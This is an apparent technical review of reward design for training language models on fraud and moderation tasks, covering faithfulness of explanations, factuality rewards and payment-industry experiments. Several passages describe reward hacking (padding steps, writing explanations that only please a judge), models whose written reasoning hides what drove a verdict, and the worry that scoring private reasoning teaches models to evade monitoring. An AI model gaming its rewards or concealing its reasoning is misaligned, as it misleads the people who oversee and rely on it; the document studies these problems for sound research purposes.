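Research on reasoning supports Lin and colleagues' worry about rewarding intermediate steps. In *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), two learned reward models scored individual steps during training. The rewards rose quickly while accuracy fell and the answers became repetitive. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes models that raised their scores by adding correct but unnecessary steps or by writing very few steps. *VeriGate* (2026) argues that a reliable check on the final answer is hard to exploit, while a learned model that scores steps has biases that training can exploit.

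*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tested step rewards using several ways of dividing answers into steps and scoring them, including with a language model as judge. None gave a useful learning signal at any of the three model sizes tested.

In the moderation studies, verdicts improved when Meta and Kuaishou rewarded reasoning, which seems to contradict these findings. One difference is that both companies scored the explanation as a whole, so a model couldn't collect a separate reward for each extra step. Meta also set a target length, which limited how much reward a model could gain by padding.

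Another difference is the reasoning reward's connection to the verdict. Kuaishou's critic saw the correct labels, and Capital One multiplied the reasoning score by the correctness reward. *Linking Process to Outcome* found that a step reward tied to the final outcome avoided the collapse. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) goes further and rewards a correct answer only when every reasoning step passes a check. It addresses the opposite problem, that an outcome reward lets a model reach correct answers through invalid reasoning.

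The studies also differ in whether they could detect reward hacking. In the reasoning experiments, hacking showed up as falling accuracy. A moderation model could learn to write explanations that merely score well with the judge while its verdicts kept improving. None of the three companies had people compare the explanations before and after adding the reasoning reward, so they could have missed this.

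Explanations are harder to judge for fraud than for moderation, because a fraud judge has no equivalent of the written moderation policy against which to check how the model weighs the evidence.

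## Experiments on rewarding explanations that are faithful to the case

A reward can require a fraud explanation to agree with the order record even when there is no written policy to check it against. Researchers call this faithfulness, but they also use the word for three other properties, and an explanation can have one without the others.

### One explanation, four tests

Suppose a model flags the Bay Shore order with 95% confidence. Its stated reasons are that the email address has three earlier cancelled orders and that the customer has since switched cards. The prompt also asked for signs of trust. The table shows invented results for this explanation.

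| Meaning of faithfulness | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The reasons match the case file | Look up both facts in the record | Pass: the record contains both |
| The explanation follows the instructions (the usage at Meta) | Compare it with the prompt | Fail: it gives no signs of trust |
| The reasons reflect what moved the verdict | Remove both facts from the record and ask again | Fail: the model still flags the order |
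| The stated confidence matches the model's own uncertainty | Sample ten answers | Fail: only six flag the order |

Everything in the explanation is true, but it would mislead an investigator who took the cancelled orders to be the reason for the flag. An explanation can also give the real reason for a flag and still be wrong about the case. This happens if the model misreads the delivery address as being in another state, flags the order for that reason and cites the mismatch in its explanation.

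A model's stated confidence can match its own uncertainty without being well calibrated. If a model flags an order in all ten samples and gives its confidence as 100%, the two match, but the model is badly calibrated if only 60% of such orders are fraudulent.

### How researchers measure faithfulness

The simplest check is a program that compares each cited fact with the record. The program has to know which field a claim refers to, so the designer may need to require a fixed form of citation. *Trading-R1* (2025), which trains a model to write investment theses, rewards claims laid out as an opinion, a quote and a source. It added this reward because earlier versions hallucinated, and it notes that a small model reasoning over a long input can become less faithful to that input. The rules it describes cover the structure and length of each claim. A genuine quote can still fail to support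 the opinion attached to it, as when an explanation cites a new card as proof of theft.

An entailment model can check claims that don't copy a field word for word. It estimates how likely it is that a piece of evidence supports a claim. *MedAgent-R1* (2026), a study of medical question answering, used such a model to select training examples, keeping those whose average score was above a threshold. But an example can have a high average even when one of its claims is invented. If nine claims score 0.98 and an invented one scores 0.05, the average is still 0.89.

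A judge can assess looser inferences, but only from the text. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that reward models have no access to the computation behind an explanation, so they can give a high score to a plausible reason that had no effect on the answer.

To find out what influenced a verdict, a researcher has to change the input and run the model again. Suppose a record shows cancelled orders and a change of card, and the model flags an order in eight of ten samples. If that falls to three of ten after the researcher deletes the cancelled orders, they affected the verdict, and the new explanations should stop mentioning them. If it stays at eight, the cancelled orders may have been irrelevant, or the change of card may have been enough by itself. Deleting both would help to tell which.

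Researchers can also test whether an explanation is faithful by adding information that shouldn't affect the answer. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, put cues into multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a cue influenced the answer. DeepSeek-R1 described the cue's influence in 59% of them, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. A fraud team could run the same test by adding the old detection system's score to the record. If adding the score changes the verdict but the explanation discusses only the delivery address, the model has left out the score's influence.

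*RFEval* (2026) alters the model's reasoning rather than the question, and checks whether the model then follows the change or openly rejects it. One failure it identifies is the "silent correction", where the final answer is right but the written reasoning leads to a different one.

### Rewarding true statements

Training for reasoning may make false statements more common. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) found that web evidence supported 44.7% of DeepSeek-R1's claims on six sets of open-ended factual questions, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning training. They then tried to reduce false claims by changing the reward.

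They used VeriScore, a program that splits an answer into separate claims, searches the web for evidence and asks a language model whether the evidence supports each claim. The original took about two minutes per answer, and they cut that to under five seconds so they could use it during training. If VeriScore finds $T$ claims and evidence for $F$ of them, the reward is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda\log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[\text{better than the reference answer}]$$

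The first term is close to precision, the share of claims that are supported. Chen and colleagues expected a model trained on precision alone to say less, because an answer with one safe fact has the same precision as one with fifty correct facts. The second term therefore rewards detail, but this can encourage padding. When they asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", an early model replied that he was an immigration lawyer and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. For the third term, a language model compares the answer with one from a reference model. This comparison is meant to keep answers relevant and useful.

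The table shows averages over the six sets for Llama-3.1-8B. In the last column, GPT-4o compared each answer with the untrained model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail ($\lambda$ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
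| Precision, relevance ($\mu$ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda$ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three ($\lambda$ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Surprisingly, the precision reward alone did not make the model say less. The reason may be the 1 in the denominator, which Chen and colleagues added to avoid dividing by zero. An answer whose claims are all supported earns 0.50 with one claim, 0.91 with ten and 0.98 with fifty. An answer with nine supported claims out of ten earns slightly more than one with four out of four (0.82 against 0.80). Selecting for plain precision, however, coincided with less detail. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model to imitate the most precise of ten sampled answers, and its supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

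Relevance suffered more than detail. When the reward had no relevance term, GPT-4o preferred the untrained model's answers to the trained model's, even though the untrained model made twice as many unsupported claims. For their main model, Chen and colleagues used precision plus relevance, with no detail term. They report one result per setting, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. At $\lambda$ = 0.01, doubling the supported claims from 30 to 60 adds only 0.007 to the reward, which seems too little to explain the large effect of the detail term in the third row.

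About a third of the main model's claims still lacked support. Chen and colleagues did not have people check the claims, which they estimated would cost about four dollars per answer. They used different language models inside VeriScore for training and for testing, but both versions could make the same mistakes because they use the same method.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) prepares a checklist of facts for each question before training, and adds smaller rewards for general quality, format and brevity. Checking answers against a checklist avoids a web search for every rollout and lets a reward also count the facts an answer leaves out.

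### Scoring steps and setting a minimum

*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) scores the reasoning as well as the answer. For reasoning with steps $z_1, \dots, z_N$, the reward is

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R_{\text{factuality}}(z_j)$$

If a response scores 1 for a right answer, plus the fraction of its reasoning steps that are true, then a right answer with three true steps and one false one scores 1.75. Deleting the false step raises the score to 2, and adding six obvious truths instead raises it to 1.9, even if neither change makes the reasoning more useful. A wrong answer with only true steps scores 1, the same as a right answer with no true steps.

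Rewarding steps can still make reasoning more faithful where outcome rewards do not. In *FaithRL* (2026), a reward for faithful steps steadily raised the share of such steps during training, while standard GRPO brought no meaningful improvement. In the paper's tests on two mathematics sets, a language model compared each sentence with a correct worked solution, which fraud orders don't have.

*MedAgent-R1* gives the model the accuracy reward only if its explanation passes the faithfulness test. Suppose three rollouts in a group of eight reach the correct verdict, but two of those three contain an invented fact. With the accuracy reward alone, all three get an advantage of +1.29. With the faithfulness condition, the truthful one gets +2.65 and the other two get −0.38, the same as the rollouts with wrong verdicts.

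However, the condition can change which verdict has the higher average reward. An explanation for "fraudulent" usually has to make specific claims, while "nothing unusual" is easy to support. Suppose that 70% of explanations for "fraudulent" pass the test and 95% of those for "legitimate" do. On orders with a 55% chance of fraud, the average reward is 0.55 × 0.70 = 0.39 for "fraudulent" and 0.45 × 0.95 = 0.43 for "legitimate", so training would favour the wrong verdict even without division by the standard deviation. The chance of fraud above which "fraudulent" has the higher average reward rises from 50% to 58%. A designer should therefore compare the pass rates for the two verdicts before using such a condition.

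The model in *MedAgent-R1* searches for its own evidence, so it can also pass by retrieving very little, which leaves it few claims to support, or by retrieving so much that something supports almost any claim. *MedAgent-R1* therefore also scores whether each search returns relevant evidence. A fraud model could manipulate its evidence in the same way if it looks up customer histories instead of receiving a fixed record.

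### Whether rewards make models disclose their real reasons

A model can be rewarded for true statements without revealing what influenced its verdict. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) studied whether outcome rewards encourage models to disclose this. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* reports that disclosure improved at first, then levelled off well short of complete. It concludes that more reinforcement learning won't be enough, and that no current method reliably improves faithfulness on measures broader than cue tests.

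Research from 2026 also found that outcome rewards can fail to make reasoning more faithful. *RFEval* found that post-training with reinforcement learning can make reasoning less faithful, and that accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for faithfulness. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* measured whether the model used its written reasoning to reach its answer, and whether that reasoning was enough to reach the answer. Training on outcomes could raise accuracy without improving either. Adding rewards for both properties helped, as did first training the model on a small set of expert reasoning.

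*Why2Speak* (2026) tried a similar reward, based on how much the model's behaviour changed when the experimenters disturbed its reasoning. It found no measurable gain over the accuracy reward or even over the untrained model. Most of the change in behaviour came from the format of the reasoning rather than its content, so the model could increase its reward by relying on the presence of some text in that position. Comparing the real reasoning with meaningless filler of the same length would separate the two effects. *Why2Speak* also trained with the accuracy reward three times and found larger differences between those runs than between rewards, so claims of improvement from a single run deserve some suspicion.

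For fraud, a designer could avoid the format problem by changing the record instead of the reasoning. The system would delete one fact at a time, sample new verdicts, and reward explanations that cite the facts whose removal changed the verdict most. Five facts with eight samples each would take 40 extra answers per order. This would also reward the model for admitting that a customer's name influenced its verdict. A judge with a rubric for good fraud analysis would probably mark that admission down, so the two rewards would conflict on the cases where disclosure matters most. Nobody seems to have tested this method on fraud.

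### Rewarding honest uncertainty

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, from June 2026, rewards a model when its stated confidence matches its own uncertainty. The model writes a confidence score $c_i$ after each sentence. The system estimates the model's actual confidence $g_i$ from how consistently the model gives the same content when sampled again. It then calculates the share of the $N$ sentences where the two are within a tolerance $\tau$:

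$$F_{\text{gold}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big(|c_i - g_i| < \tau\big)$$

The reward combines faithfulness with accuracy, calibration and format. The method's main addition is a self-assessment. The model predicts its own share of matching scores, $F_{\text{pred}}$, and the system calculates

$$Z = 1 - (F_{\text{pred}} - F_{\text{gold}})^2$$

If a rollout's faithfulness reward is above the group's average, the system multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage by $1+Z$. For example, if that part is 0.20 and 80% of the scores match, it rises to 0.40 when the model predicted 90%, but only to 0.30 when the model predicted 10%.

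The researchers trained on 2,000 factual questions from PopQA and tested on ten datasets. Their faithfulness score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match.

| | Llama3.1-8B faithfulness | Llama3.1-8B accuracy | Qwen3-8B faithfulness | Qwen3-8B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| Without self-assessment | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
| With self-assessment | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

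Without self-assessment, Qwen reached 0.75 on PopQA but only 0.20 on HaluEval, a test of hallucination detection. It had apparently learned how to state confidence on one kind of question. Self-assessment removed most of this gap. The Brier score, which measures how well a model's sampled confidence matches its accuracy, improved from 0.26 to 0.19 for Qwen but worsened from 0.20 to 0.26 for Llama.

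A payment company needs calibrated probabilities more than this kind of faithfulness. If a model approves every order in a group with a 10% fraud rate, its samples always agree, so the faithfulness reward is highest when it states 100% confidence, while a Brier penalty is lowest at 90%. This gap could grow during training, since Meta's moderation models gave more consistent verdicts after reinforcement learning.

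### The dispute over scoring private reasoning

Many reasoning models write private reasoning before they write an answer for the user. Rewarding individual steps of that reasoning may teach a model to write acceptable reasoning instead of revealing how it reached its answer. Suppose a fraud model writes that a customer's foreign name makes an order suspicious, and a judge penalises the sentence. The model can avoid the penalty by no longer using the name in its judgement, or by still using it without mentioning it. The second may be easier to learn, and would make the prejudice harder to find.

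Chua and Evans's cue test gave some evidence that reward models make responses less faithful. AI developers also worry about hidden misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model is easier to monitor if it states its intention to cheat in its reasoning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the reinforcement learning guidelines OpenAI published in September 2026 recommend that automated graders "should not be able to see" a model's step-by-step reasoning, to keep models from evading monitoring. The newsletter post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* lists "Prevent training on chain-of-thought" among the headings. The guidelines are recommendations to developers, and neither account establishes that all of OpenAI's own graders already work this way.

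The usual reply is that a designer can score the delivered explanation without scoring the private reasoning. Chen and colleagues did this by applying VeriScore and the relevance judge only to the final answer. Their update still changed the private reasoning, because every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so reasoning that led to well-supported answers became more likely. But making the reasoning itself look good earned no reward, which removes the direct incentive to hide things there. Habits learned for the explanation could still spread to the reasoning, because the same weights produce both.

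Lin and colleagues' format makes it difficult to separate the model's working from its explanation for the investigator, because the reasons before the verdict can serve as both. Any faithfulness reward on those reasons would score the working too. To separate them, a designer would have to add a private section for the working before the explanation. The designer would also need to monitor that section, since Meta's explanations shrank almost to nothing when no reward depended on them. But if the private reasoning stays readable, investigators can compare it with the explanation and look for reasons that appear in only one of them.

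### A faithfulness reward for fraud

No published fraud study appears to have trained a model with an explicit faithfulness reward. Lin and colleagues recommended one after their 14B model's explanations became less faithful to the record, but did not test it. *Trading-R1* is a related example, but its task is investment.

Fraud is in one way easier than the open-ended questions that Chen and colleagues used, because an order record has a limited number of fields. A program can check many claims directly and count important omissions, whereas nobody can list every relevant fact about a person's life. For the Bay Shore order, suppose the designer lists three important facts: the cancelled orders, the change of card and the matching location. One explanation states only that the delivery address is valid. Another gives all three facts and invents a fourth. Precision alone gives the first explanation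 1.00 and the second 0.75. F1, which combines precision with the share of important facts covered, gives the first 0 and the second 0.86. An explanation with all three facts and no invention gets 1.

If all eight rollouts approve an order labelled fraudulent, this reward also does less harm than a judge's score for how well the explanation is argued. It reinforces the most accurate and complete account of the record. That account includes the cancelled orders, which might lead an investigator to overrule the approval.

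## Tests on payment records and reports from working systems

Most of the training experiments so far used a few thousand cases, synthetic data or questions from other fields. Payment companies can test a reward on millions of real payments from a later period, and some have published results from systems in daily use. These tests measure decisions, not explanations, so they provide little evidence about rewards for reasoning.

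### eBay's first system

eBay can block a payment before it asks the card issuer for authorisation, or afterwards, once the issuer has agreed. It wants to stop most fraud at the earlier stage, to avoid penalties from issuers. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Enhanced Self-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Step E-Commerce Payment Fraud Risk Detection*, trained a small neural network, the policy, to block or pass each payment at both stages. The policy doesn't read the order record. It receives risk scores from eBay's existing models.

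The language model in this system never judges a payment, and its own weights don't change. It writes the short program that calculates the policy's reward, in a repeated loop:

1. The language model reads a description of the task and the best reward program so far, and writes about ten new ones.
2. An automatic check rejects programs that don't have the required structure, and the language model replaces them.
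3. The system trains a new policy with each reward on past payments.
4. It measures each policy's precision at 80%, 85% and 90% recall.
5. It adds the results to the prompt for the next round. If every reward failed, the language model first writes notes on what went wrong.

Over about 60 rounds, the loop trains roughly 600 policies. Precision here is the share of blocked money that was fraudulent, and recall is the share of fraudulent money that the policy blocked.

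The policy learns through REINFORCE, an older algorithm that multiplies each update by the reward itself. Unlike standard GRPO, it doesn't divide by a group's standard deviation, which would cancel the effect of cost weights in the reward.

For comparison, Qu and colleagues designed a reward by hand. They started from the requirement that precision at each stage exceed a target $\alpha$. If $TP$ is the fraudulent money blocked and $FP$ the legitimate money blocked, then

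$$\frac{TP}{TP+FP} > \alpha \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad (1-\alpha)\,TP - \alpha\,FP > 0$$

and they used the left side of the second inequality as the reward. Blocking a payment with fraud probability $q$ then earns $(1-\alpha)q - \alpha(1-q) = q - \alpha$ per dollar, and passing it earns nothing, so the policy should block whenever $q$ exceeds $\alpha$. This is stricter than the original requirement. With a target of 50%, blocking equal amounts of money at 90% and 30% risk gives 60% precision, which is acceptable, but the reward still discourages blocking the payments at 30%.

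The language models wrote quite different rewards. Without an example to copy, Mixtral-8x7B gave 1.2 for fraud blocked at the first stage and 0.9 at the second, and subtracted 0.5 for a missed fraud and 0.1 for a false block. At the first stage alone, these rewards favour blocking any payment with a fraud probability above 0.1/1.8, or 5.6%. The program multiplies the rewards by the payment's dollar value, but its last line divides by the same value, so a 20-dollar fraud counts as much as a 2,000-dollar one. This looks like a mistake, because eBay wanted to maximise money, but anyone who reads the program can find it.

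The table shows precision on 522,105 payments from the second half of September 2023. The last two columns are for Mixtral-8x7B. Two other language models, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, gave broadly similar results.

| Recall | Production score | Hand-designed reward | Written without examples | Written with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 66.6% | 69.7% | 72.7% | 73.4% |
| 85% | 58.8% | 64.2% | 69.6% | 70.7% |
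| 90% | 51.3% | 55.7% | 57.4% | 58.0% |

These gains are probably overstated. The language model received feedback from the test data, so the loop may have picked the one of 600 policies that did best by chance on the payments in the table, only 825 of which were fraudulent. The policies still outperformed the production score in a later, more convincing test on 6.17 million payments from November 2023 to April 2024.

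Even there, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. The production score uses only information from before authorisation, while the policy also uses scores from after it. The hand-designed reward is a fairer baseline because it uses the same policy, but only the language model had 600 attempts at designing a reward. A random search over the four amounts in the reward, also with 600 attempts, would show whether the language model contributed anything beyond repeated trials.

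### A reward for blocked payments

The first system trained only on payments that eBay had approved, so its labels excluded blocked payments. The 2026 successor by Qu and colleagues includes them. They trained it on payments from February 2026, chose among the rewards using payments from March, and ran the final test on payments from April to July. This separation removes the earlier doubt about feedback from test data.

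For labelled payments, the winning reward gives +2 for a caught fraud, −3 for a false block and −2 for a missed fraud. At a single stage, blocking a payment with fraud probability $q$ earns $2q - 3(1-q)$ and passing it earns $-2q$. Blocking is better when

$$2q - 3(1-q) > -2q \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q > \tfrac{3}{7} \approx 43\%$$

Two other parts of the program change this cut-off. The policy receives the penalty twice for a fraud it passes at both stages, which encourages early blocking. The program also multiplies each reward by the payment's dollar amount and a sampling weight, then limits the result to between −2 and +2. If these weights are in ordinary dollars, nearly every payment reaches the limit. The penalty for a false block is then 2 instead of 3, and a 50-dollar payment counts as much as a 5,000-dollar one.

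| Fraud probability above which blocking earns more | One stage | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Without the limit | 43% | 34% |
| With every reward at the limit | 33% | 25% |

The second column assumes the risk doesn't change between the stages. It is unclear from the published program which row applies, because other code may rescale the weights first. In the tests, Qu and colleagues chose thresholds on the policy's output to reach each target recall, so the reward's cut-off affected what the policy learned but not how many payments it blocked.

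Blocked payments have no label, so the language model had to invent a reward for them. It received 14 pieces of evidence for each one, including scores from two older generations of models, four scores from the newest models, the type of buyer and the payment method. Qu and colleagues expected the reward to compare the old scores with the new ones. The winning program converts two of the old scores to the new scale and then never uses them. It relies on one new score $c$ and a threshold $t$ that depends on the type of buyer:

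$$R_{\text{block}} = \max(c-t,\,0) - 2\max(t-0.2-c,\,0)$$

$$R_{\text{pass}} = \max(t-c,\,0) - 2\max(c-t-0.05,\,0)$$

At the first stage, the program multiplies both by 1.8 and adds 0.5 for blocking. It then applies another weight, which depends on the type of buyer and is 1 for established customers.

This bonus lowers the real threshold. For established customers, $t$ is 0.70, but blocking immediately earns more than passing for any score above about 0.52. At a score of 0.60, for example, passing the payment earns 0.18 at the first stage and 0.10 at the second, while blocking it immediately earns 0.50. The prompt also described customers who return after a long absence as "historically over-blocked", yet the program gives them a threshold of 0.50, the second lowest of the six groups.

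### What the later test found

The table shows precision over the four test months. The labelled-only agent comes from rerunning the 2025 method on the same data with the same number of attempts.

| Recall | Production score | Labelled-only agent | Agent trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 47.1% | 50.4% | 55.2% |
| 85% | 40.0% | 44.0% | 46.4% |
| 90% | 29.9% | 33.0% | 35.9% |

At 80% recall, the production score blocks $112 of legitimate payments for every $100 of fraud it stops, while the new agent blocks $81. Of the fraudulent money the new agent blocks at 90% recall, it blocks 64.8% at the first stage, compared with 12.5% for the labelled-only agent.

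The advantage over the labelled-only agent is less stable than it appears from the pooled figures. The next table shows it by month, in percentage points.

| Recall | April | May | June | July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | +2.8 | +1.0 | +1.9 | +4.8 |
| 85% | +2.8 | −5.3 | −1.2 | +5.0 |
| 90% | −2.1 | −1.4 | −7.2 | +3.8 |

At 90% recall, the new agent does worse in three of the four months but better by 3.0 points when the months are pooled. One possible reason is that each monthly figure uses thresholds chosen for that month, while the pooled figure uses one pair of thresholds throughout, which favours an agent whose scores keep the same meaning from month to month. That consistency would be useful, since a company has to set its thresholds before the month's disputes arrive. Another possible reason is that July involved more money.

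Qu and colleagues trained each agent three times and say that the results varied, but they don't report by how much. Without that figure, it's hard to tell whether a difference of two or three points comes from the reward or from chance variation between runs.

### Agreement with a score

The score $c$ that determines the reward on blocked payments is also one of the policy's inputs. The policy can therefore earn nearly the full reward on the 3.91 million blocked payments, about two-thirds of its training data, by comparing $c$ with a threshold, whether or not the payments were fraudulent. This reward contains no new information about fraud and trains the policy to agree with an existing model on payments that have no labels to show when that model is wrong.

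If the newest model shares the gaps in the approved payments, this reward will have the same gaps. In the earlier example, orders were blocked because of a device signal, and most were fraudulent. A newest model without that signal would score those orders as low risk, so the reward would favour approving them. Qu and colleagues acknowledge this risk and warn against treating the rewards as labels.

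Agreement with the score could still help. Few approved payments have high scores, because the old system blocked most of the risky ones, so a policy that learns only from approved payments has few high-scoring examples to learn from. But the bonus for early blocking could also explain part of the gain, as could the labelled reward, which the language model developed separately for each agent. Three more runs would help to separate these explanations: one with the same labelled reward and no blocked payments, one with only the early-blocking bonus on blocked payments, and one with the scores shuffled among the blocked payments.

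The test can't show whether the agent judges blocked payments correctly, because it includes only payments that eBay approved. "80% recall" therefore means that the agent caught 80% of the fraudulent money that got past the old system. The new reward was meant to correct for the missing blocked payments, but the test lacks them too. Letting a random sample of blocked payments through would provide the missing data for both training and testing.

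This probably also makes the comparison with production too favourable to the agents. In the earlier example with 1,000 orders, the old system blocked 60 of the 100 frauds and approved the other 40. A test on approved orders contains only the 40 frauds that the old system missed. A new model that catches 30 of them looks far better than the old one, even if it would have missed many of the 60. If the production score helped decide which payments eBay blocked, it is at the same disadvantage here. The comparison between the two agents is less affected, since neither of them chose the payments.

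### Rewards for inventing fraud

Two other companies use rewards to train a generator of artificial fraud, which then provides extra training examples for a detector. In Amazon's system, Singh, Kumar and Nagarajan (2026), in *ProFraudGuard*, wanted to recognise fraudulent business accounts at registration, when little is known beyond a business name and an email address. A language model writes fake registrations and learns through GRPO from the reward

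$$R = w_1\big(-\log D(x)\big) + w_2 R_{\text{novel}} + w_3 R_{\text{format}} + w_4 R_{\text{penalty}}$$

Here $D(x)$ is the detector's estimated probability that registration $x$ is fraudulent. A registration scored at 0.9 earns 0.11 from the first term, and one scored at 0.1 earns 2.30. The second term rewards differences from past registrations, the third rewards valid formatting, and the last penalises imitation of honest registrations. The detector then trains on real and generated registrations, and the cycle repeats six times.

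This reward doesn't test whether a generated registration is fraudulent, yet the system labels all of them as fraud. A business name and email address that resemble nothing in the records and that the detector rates as harmless could just as well belong to an unusual honest business. The detector may learn to reject such businesses too.

The first detector trained on 200,000 past registrations. Singh and colleagues also tried adding about 50,000 fakes from a language model that didn't learn from the detector. They tested all three versions on about 18,000 investigator-labelled registrations from a later month.

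| Training | Precision in the riskiest 10% | Area under precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|
| Past registrations | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| Plus fakes from a fixed generator | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Plus fakes from the trained generator | 0.91 | 0.59 |

In a group of about 1,800 registrations, the increase from 0.86 to 0.91 means roughly 90 more frauds. Both of the later detectors also trained on three months of recent registrations, so comparing them with each other is the better test of the generator. Singh and colleagues conclude that all four parts of the reward are necessary, but they never trained with any one part removed.

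They also report that the system found 21.51% more fraud than Amazon's existing systems in one week of registrations. The detector without generated data accounts for 18.46 points, and the trained generator adds the other 3.05. They don't report how many honest businesses the detector flagged that week. Their estimate of 17.6% higher annual savings comes from an offline analysis.

Ant International, a payment company, tries to keep the generated fraud realistic by learning the reward from the behaviour of real fraudsters. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes its system, PaySeqGen. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from observed behaviour instead of starting with one. PaySeqGen represents each step in a series of payments with features such as "switched cards but kept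 the same device after a rejection", and the reward is a weighted sum of these features. If real fraudsters make this switch in 30% of steps and the generator does so in 10%, training raises the weight on that feature until the generator does it more often.

The tests include a useful control that just adds copies of real fraud cases. The table shows the change in recall, in percentage points, when each detector flags the riskiest 2% of payments. The first detector is a production model.

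| Added training data | Production | TabFormer | GraphSAGE | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of real fraud | +1.1 | −1.7 | +1.1 | +0.3 |
| PaySeqGen | +1.6 | −1.6 | +4.6 | 0.0 |
| PaySeqGen, reward ignores how fraudsters react to rejections | +0.7 | −1.9 | +1.3 | −0.2 |

Copying real cases gave two-thirds of the benefit on the production detector and worked better than the generator for XGBoost. The design of the reward matters. Without the reward terms for reactions to earlier results, the generator did worse than copying on three of the four detectors (last row).

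### Auditing a judge with past decisions

A model can learn to get higher scores from its judge without improving, so Intuit, which makes accounting software, looked for an independent check in its business records. In *GRPO for Financial Advice Generation*, Ben Shoham, Harsola and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to recommend one action that would raise a company's gross profit. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each recommendation on ten yes-or-no criteria, such as whether it cited a number from the accounts. Advice that would seriously harm the business got a reward of zero.

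In early runs, the model drifted away from its starting point without a KL penalty, and without a length penalty its reasoning grew until the output became unusable. In Meta's moderation experiments, the reasoning had instead shrunk almost to nothing, so rewarding accurate verdicts and rewarding a judge's approval can push length in opposite directions.

For the audit, a separate language model sorts each recommendation into one of 60 types of action. A statistical model then estimates how much each type raised profit growth in companies that had tried it. Let $A$ be 1 if a company took the action and 0 otherwise, $Y$ its actual growth, $e$ the estimated probability that a company like it would take the action, and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ its predicted growth with and without the action. The estimate for that company is

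$$\phi = \mu_1 - \mu_0 + \frac{A}{e}(Y-\mu_1) - \frac{1-A}{1-e}(Y-\mu_0)$$

Suppose a company's predicted growth is 5% with the action and 3% without it. If the company had a 25% chance of taking the action, took it and grew by 6%, the estimated effect is (5 − 3) + (6 − 5)/0.25 = 6 percentage points. The prediction error of 1 point is multiplied by four because only a quarter of such companies take the action. Single estimates are very noisy, so the audit averages them over similar companies. The method is "doubly robust", meaning the average is right if either the predicted growth or the predicted probability of taking the action is right.

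In the table, lift is the average estimated effect on yearly profit growth, and the downside rate is the share of recommendations with a negative estimated effect.

| Model | Judge's score out of 10 | Estimated lift | Downside rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B after training | 9.51 | 0.0228 | 15.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B before training | 8.46 | 0.0170 | 19.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.37 | 0.0104 | 23.2% |
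| GPT-5.4 | 8.95 | 0.0082 | 32.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.71 | 0.0028 | 32.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, the judge | 8.98 | −0.0025 | 36.2% |

Training improved both measures, which is some evidence that the model learned more than how to score well with the judge. Otherwise, the judge's scores were a poor predictor of the audit results. The judge ranked the untrained Qwen model last, while the audit ranked it second, and the judge's own advice had a negative estimated lift. The headline result is that the trained model has about twice the lift of the best commercial model, but slightly more than half of that gap existed before training.

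The audit measures only the type of action, so raising prices by 2% and by 50% would probably count as the same advice. It leaves out recommendations that match none of the 60 types. Company owners may have chosen an action for reasons that don't appear in the accounts, and a doubly robust method doesn't correct for that. The reported uncertainty covers repeated runs with the estimated effects held fixed, so it leaves out errors in those estimates. Ben Shoham and colleagues had no randomised experiments to compare with, and they describe the audit as a complement to the judge, not as proof of higher profits.

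The same audit would fail on eBay's blocked payments. The formula divides by the probability of each action, and if the old system always blocks a certain kind of payment, the probability of approving it is zero. Approving some of these payments at random would solve this problem too, because it would raise that probability above zero.

### Live comparisons

WeChat Pay, a Chinese payment service, provides the clearest report on a working language model trained partly with reinforcement learning. The model reads merchants' profiles and customer complaints, and ranks the merchants by risk. *SeqLLM* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares this model with a successor that also reads each merchant's payment history and learned from labelled examples, without reinforcement learning. Both models ranked the same merchants every day for three months, and the test results did not affect decisions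 or labels.

The older model's precision was 92.0% and the successor's was 97.5%. The older model is evidence that such training can produce a useful system, but the comparison is weak evidence about reinforcement learning because the successor had more information. When Li and colleagues gave the older model the payment history as text, its precision fell to 83.0%, so how a model receives information can matter more than most changes to the reward, which gain only a few points.

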